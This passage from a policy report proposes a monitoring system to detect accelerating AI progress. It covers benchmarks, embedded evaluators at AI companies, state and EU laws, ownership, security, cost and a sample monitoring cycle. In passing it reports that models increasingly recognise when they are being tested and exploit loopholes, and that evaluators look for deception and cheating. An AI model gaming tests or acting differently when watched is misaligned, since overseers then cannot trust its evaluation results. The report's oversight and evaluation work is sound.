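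Todd's explanation for the errors supports the case for monitoring. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster trend of 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. By the end of the year, Todd had recognised that the faster trend was continuing, and the forecasts improved. A live detector could probably have confirmed this some months earlier. Todd had also misread the S-curve, treating a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step when on most benchmarks it represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. A combined index corrects for that automatically.

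But these forecasts were about capability and revenue, not harm. Todd notes that most forecasters rightly expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now. The errors all come from one period of fast progress, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to dozens. They also don't show that an official who received an alarm would have believed it. After METR published its evidence of a faster trend in March 2025, many forecasters still expected slower progress.

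After so many surprises, people could also overcorrect. Someone who now thinks an acceleration is 50% likely would learn more if the detector raised no alarm than if it raised another, since the absence of an alarm would lower the probability to 14% on the earlier assumptions. So besides alerting sceptics, a monitor can be useful to worried officials when it raises no alarm.

### Acting early on thin evidence or late on good evidence

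Officials who receive an alarm face the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe. They can act on a probability of 21% or wait for investigators to confirm the alarm. Waiting would let them avoid responding to false alarms, but if the acceleration compounds, confirmation may come after the danger point, when a response is useless.

The cost–loss model shows how likely a late confirmation has to be before acting at once is better than waiting for it. This table uses the earlier invented costs. It assumes that the investigation always reaches the right answer, and that a measure taken after confirmation works as well as one taken at once, unless the confirmation comes too late.

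| Measure | Act at once if the chance of a late confirmation is above |
|---|---|
| Extra security and oversight | 20% |
| A training delay of several weeks | 66% |
| A year-long slowdown, cancelled if the alarm is false | 78% |

Cheap measures, such as better security, are worth starting immediately if there is at least a one-in-five chance that confirmation will come too late. The slowdown is worth starting immediately only if officials are fairly sure that ten weeks of investigation would take too long. The one-in-five threshold divides the two sides of the debate about self-improving AI. Erdil gives a 10–20% chance of explosive progress within three years and could reasonably wait for confirmation. Kokotajlo puts the chance at over 50% and should want better security at once. Both figures are only rough guides to the chance that confirmation will come too late.

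Giving investigators access to companies in advance makes the choice easier by shortening the wait. Expiry dates reduce the opposite risk, that a hasty measure becomes permanent. An emergency order could lapse after three months unless the investigation had confirmed the acceleration, so officials who wanted to keep the order would have to show evidence.

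## What a monitoring system needs

Besides investigators with access to companies, an early-warning system needs tests on which the best models can still improve, fair comparisons with older models, timely scores for unreleased models, a detection rule set in advance, and an owner whom governments listen to. Most of these parts exist somewhere in late 2026, but nobody has combined them.

### A steady supply of tests

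A benchmark is most informative about a model that scores between about 10% and 90% on it. The frontier crosses that range in about 21 ECI points on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, which takes 18 months at 14 points a year. To keep a dozen such benchmarks in use, a monitor would need about eight new ones a year. If the pace doubled, each would last only nine months, and the monitor would need 16 a year. The monitor therefore needs a reserve of harder tests before an acceleration starts.

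Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. A monitor should therefore start running a new test early but include it in the index only once several models have scores in the middle range. It should also fix the list of tests in advance. Under Ho and colleagues' method, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves doubles its weight, so a change to the list could unintentionally move the index.

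Keeping questions private protects against leaks, but testing a model requires sending it the questions. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and host, METR looks for a hosting company that keeps no record of what users send. Few private test sets cover anything except mathematics, software and security, and the most important gap is research judgement.

Human baselines are the most expensive part of a time-horizon test. The people METR hires have about five years of relevant experience on average. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, three attempts at a 40-hour task cost at least $6,000, and failed attempts add to that. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow tenfold in a year. The equivalent task will then take 400 hours, and three attempts will cost at least $60,000.

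Timing people on frontier tasks may become impractical within a year or two. A monitor could rely mainly on an index like the ECI, which doesn't need human times, and time people on only a small sample of tasks to help officials understand what the numbers mean.

### The same conditions for old and new models

A fair comparison requires the same tasks, tools and computing limits for every model. METR's procedure is a reasonable template. Its staff first try a new model on a small practice set, where they choose the software that gives it tools and fix any faults. They then run the full evaluation, about 1,000 runs on a separate test set. Software and human reviewers look for cheating, and METR also checks that the model had enough computing power to finish. The runs could in theory take a day, but the whole process takes at least one or two weeks because equipment breaks and tasks need repairs.

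Access to older models is harder to arrange, because companies withdraw them. A monitor could ask each company to keep two or three retired frontier models available for testing. It could also use open-weight models as permanent reference points, since nobody can withdraw a copy the monitor already holds. But open-weight models are some months behind the frontier, so the monitor can't use them to link the hardest tests.

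Test results may not be comparable even when the conditions are identical. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. A monitor therefore needs to read the models' reasoning as well as their final answers, but outside customers often can't see that reasoning.

### Voluntary access to unreleased models

Even for public models, independent scores can take weeks. METR added a time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 less than four weeks after its release, but took 11 weeks for Gemini 3 Pro. In May 2026 it listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among recent models without an estimate. It attributes such gaps to limited capacity.

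Testing only released models would also miss what happens before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which evaluates models for signs of deception, is mainly concerned with models that act against their developers, but the same reasoning applies to the pace of progress.

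Companies can share unreleased models when they want to. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' unedited reasoning. Apart from exceptions METR identified, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. The exercise assessed the risk from misbehaving AI agents over a single month and didn't measure a trend, but a monitor could use the same arrangements every quarter.

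Since September, Anthropic and OpenAI have also brought evaluators into their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment and workspace. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's reports.

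OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The assessors' terms vary and are narrower than Altman's promise suggested.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators can examine | Main limit on what the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and systems, with six staff | Anthropic can redact sensitive information |
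| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, with six staff for four months | Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The assessment initially covers one training run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and OpenAI's own alignment tests, for six weeks | Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
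| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | The main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

METR's work at Anthropic covered the pace of progress, but none of the OpenAI assignments does. The restriction in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* would especially damage an early-warning system, because it rules out publishing the scores such a system needs. Transluce can give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the committee has no duty to warn a government.

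Critics also object to the limits on assessors' conversations with employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who says that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they can talk in any depth. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

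These limits would have little effect on collecting scores, but they would make it much harder to find the cause of an acceleration, as METR's interviews at Anthropic showed.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible for a security flaw, because publishing it early would help attackers. A capability score doesn't justify the same delay, because the company has nothing to fix.

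OpenAI recently chose to publish figures on its models' perplexity over time, which Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a falling figure indicates progress. If every company regularly published perplexity figures, measured on text that none of their models had seen, these could complement benchmark scores.

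### What the law requires

Companies can't withdraw from legal duties as easily as from voluntary agreements, but current legal duties provide much less information about the pace of progress.

California's SB 53, already in force, places its strictest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from using models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those internal risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. When they release a model, they must publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators.

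The quarterly summary comes close to what a monitor needs, because it covers models before release. But it concerns catastrophic risk, not capability. The law also doesn't specify any tests, so a company could comply without reporting any benchmark scores. The summaries go to an emergency office, which doesn't normally analyse AI trends.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the state then amended it to bring it closer to California's law. It applies from January 2027. Companies will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the companies. The shorter deadline wouldn't give an earlier warning of an acceleration in AI progress, because an acceleration isn't a safety incident.

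The EU has stronger powers under its AI Act, which imposes binding duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The Code of Practice published in July 2025 offers them a voluntary way to show compliance. Signatories give the European AI Office a report on each such model, including evaluation results, around the time they put it on the market. They update the report at least every six months while the model is among their most capable. Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and impose fines.

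These duties mostly begin when a model reaches the European market. The Code also expects companies to assess risks during development. However, a recital in the AI Act, which guides how the law is interpreted, excludes models used for purely internal processes if they aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company could argue that this exemption covers a model used only for research, and a regulator could reply that the model is essential to the products it helps to build. An acceleration might become dangerous before the question is settled.

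A more useful yet simple rule could require a company to let an approved monitor run a common set of tests on a new frontier model within a few weeks of letting staff use it for research. This goes slightly further than the 90-day reporting that Charnock and colleagues propose, because the monitor would do the testing. Companies could keep their training methods secret, and regulators wouldn't have to decide whether the model was dangerous before learning how capable it was.

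### A rule published in advance and an investigation that follows

A monitor that chooses its method after seeing the scores can pick one that shows an acceleration or one that doesn't. Before each year begins, it should publish the version of the index it will use, the old pace and its margin of error, the threshold for an alarm, and the chance of a false alarm by a stated date. It should also explain how it will handle revisions to the index, because these could have determined whether the autumn's results set off an alarm.

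The running-sum rule could serve as a starting point, with two thresholds:

| Threshold | A doubled pace triggers it after about | Chance of a false alarm within two years | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 months | One in three | Analysts recheck the data and ask companies for more |
| 3.5 | 6 months | 8% | The monitor informs ministers and starts a full investigation |

The monitor would first have to test the rule on realistic simulated histories. Anthropic and OpenAI have published thresholds for their own pace of progress, but no outside monitor has publicly committed to such a rule. Epoch AI has the data to apply one now.

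After an alarm, investigators would need figures on compute, staff, efficiency and the work of AI agents. An investigation as long as METR's eleven-week one at Anthropic could use up most of a short lead time. Companies could shorten the investigation by updating these figures every quarter in a standard form, so that investigators would start with a baseline.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests building assessments around specific claims that evaluators can confirm or refute. For instance, a company could state that its pace of progress is less than 1.5 times its earlier pace, or that extra computing power explains most of the increase. Evaluators would then know which records to request, and the public would know what the evaluators had checked.

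Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that this field is ready for auditing. Financial auditors check accounts against settled standards, but researchers have no agreed way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra therefore wants more of the evidence to be public, so that other researchers can help develop standards. The argument applies less to a score on a fixed test than to the cause of an acceleration, which METR and Anthropic found hard to judge even with all the evidence. A monitor could reasonably keep some raw data confidential, but its method and the reasons for its conclusion should be open to criticism.

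### Who could run the system

Whittlestone and Clark propose that governments set the goals of monitoring and own the core data and tools, while contractors and universities do some of the work. They argue that this would connect the results to policy, build technical skill in the civil service, and make governments less dependent on outsiders.

Five existing organisations could take on all or part of the job.

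| Organisation | Main strength | Main weakness as owner |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Maintains the ECI and publishes its data | Relies mostly on released models and has no official role |
| METR | Has already investigated the pace inside a company | Depends on companies' consent and has few staff |
| UK AI Security Institute | Belongs to a government department and has a large technical staff | Can't compel companies to provide access |
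| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Belongs to the government with most influence over the leading companies | Relies on voluntary agreements, and its priorities can change with the administration |
| EU AI Office | Can demand information and impose fines | Has less experience of testing, and its powers over purely internal models are uncertain |

The UK institute looks like the strongest candidate technically. It can brief ministers directly, but most of the leading companies are American, so a British minister could do little to slow them. CAISI is better placed to reach people who could slow them. Its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also set a relevant precedent in 2019 when it published a comparison of more than a hundred facial recognition systems from many companies, as Whittlestone and Clark describe.

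A partnership between existing organizations could probably start sooner than a new agency. CAISI and the UK institute could own the tests and receive the scores, Epoch AI could calculate the index, and METR could investigate alarms. METR already works with the UK institute, a NIST consortium and the European AI Office. The AI Office could use its powers if a company refused to cooperate.

The owner also needs independence from politicians. A minister who had promised an AI boom might want to delay an alarming result. National statistics offices deal with the same pressure by publishing inflation figures on dates fixed in advance, and an AI monitor could do the same. It could brief ministers shortly before publication without letting them block it.

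### Several companies and countries

A single company could accelerate while the rest stayed on trend, so the monitor should publish a trend for each company as well as for the frontier. The four companies in METR's spring exercise would be a good start, but the exercise didn't include Elon Musk's xAI or any Chinese developer.

Outsiders can test many Chinese models after release because the companies publish the weights. METR has measured models from DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen) and Moonshot (Kimi). Outsiders lack comparable access to unreleased Chinese models, and Chinese companies are unlikely to hand them to an American or British agency. A Chinese body could run the same tests and publish only the pace of progress, but other governments could not easily check its figures.

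If coverage is voluntary, a company could also take part while its progress is ordinary and withdraw once that progress speeds up, just as the programmers who gained most from AI dropped out of METR's trial. The average pace of the remaining companies might then fall during an acceleration. Each published reading should therefore list the companies it covers, and a withdrawal should be grounds for investigation.

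### Secrecy and security

Anthropic argues that it can't publish all its safety evidence because some of it would help criminals and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The argument is strong for training methods but weaker for test scores, which show competitors roughly how far ahead a company is but not how it got there. If even the scores are too sensitive, the monitor could publish only the ratio of the new pace of progress to the old one.

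Unpublished scores could also affect a publicly traded company's share price, so the monitor's staff and any officials who received early results would need to follow strict rules on trading.

Security is harder because the company wants to protect its model and the monitor wants to protect its questions. If the company runs the tests, its staff may see the questions. If the monitor runs them on its own computers, it becomes a target for anyone who wants access to the model. A secure room at the company, with equipment that both sides have inspected, could protect both. OpenAI's rules for assessors already provide for a secure environment on its premises.

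Attackers have already targeted evaluators. METR (2026) reports that in March attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May others probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

METR (2026) also describes sorting information into six levels of confidentiality to limit leaks by its own people. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. A government monitor would need similar rules but would also have to let a few officials see the results immediately. The monitoring system doesn't need copies of model weights, which are by far the most valuable thing to steal.

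### Cost

No one has published a budget for a complete system, so this one is a rough illustration. The number of tasks, the cost per run and the salaries are assumptions. The $150 hourly rate is what METR paid programmers in its first productivity trial.

| Item | Assumptions | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| People attempting new tasks | 60 tasks of 40 hours and ten of 160 hours, three attempts each, at $150 an hour | $1.8 million |
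| Test runs | 40 evaluations of old and new models, each with 1,000 runs at $50 | $2 million |
| Staff | 20 people at $300,000 each, including overheads | $6 million |
| Total | | $9.8 million |

For comparison, METR (2025) said that each of its main workstreams could use about $5 million in 2026. Security would add to the total, and long agent runs could cost far more than $50 each. Even if the system cost five times as much, that would be about 0.05% of the $100 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning by July. Skilled staff are probably scarcer than money, since they can earn much more at the companies they would be testing.

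### Capture by the companies measured

An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill may avoid unwelcome conclusions. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that the shared research centre where it works also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that accountants would generally have to step aside from an audit if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing.

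METR openly criticised Anthropic's August wording in its November findings. A captured evaluator would have had little reason to publish those findings, so they are evidence against the strongest version of this charge. But Gyges's point about authority still holds, because a company that disliked such a finding could decline to invite METR back.

Money and ownership create other conflicts. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI supplies the computing power and has to approve the staff. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. A company that its client might want to buy is poorly placed to inspect that client independently, even if its technical work is excellent.

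Funding from governments or a compulsory levy on the industry would reduce this dependence, as long as companies couldn't choose who inspected them. Evaluators could also rotate between companies and wait a year or two before taking a job at one they had assessed. OpenAI already includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods in its rules. A legal right of access would matter most, because it would remove a company's power to end an inspection.

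A government-owned monitor is also at risk of capture by the industry. A ministry that wants AI investment may share the industry's interests, and many of its experts may have worked for AI companies. Publishing the scores and the detection rule is the best protection, because it lets outsiders repeat the calculation no matter who runs the monitor.

### One monitoring cycle

In this sketch, a cycle begins when a company's staff start using a new frontier model for research. The target times are ambitious but leave 16 days for testing and checking, slightly more than METR's minimum of one to two weeks.

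| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | Staff at the company begin to use the model for research |
| 3 | The company notifies the monitor and provides access in a secure environment |
| 7 | The monitor completes practice runs and fixes the test conditions |
| 14 | The full set of tests ends, including runs on two older models |
| 19 | Reviewers finish checking for cheating, faulty tasks and signs that the model recognised the tests |
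| 21 | The monitor updates the index, applies its published rule and informs officials |
| 26 | The company finishes checking the draft for confidential details, with no right to remove the score |
| 28 | The monitor publishes the score, the pace with its margin of error, and whether the rule has raised an alarm |
| 51 | If there was an alarm, investigators report on its cause |

In the central example, the observation lag would fall from three months to three weeks, and confirmation time from two and a half months to one. Together these changes would add nearly four months of lead time. If the pace doubled and stayed there, officials would have about 11 months instead of seven and a half. If it kept doubling every six months, they would have three months instead of learning of the acceleration too late.

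The detection delay would still be about five months, unless scores for unreleased models shortened it by providing more observations.
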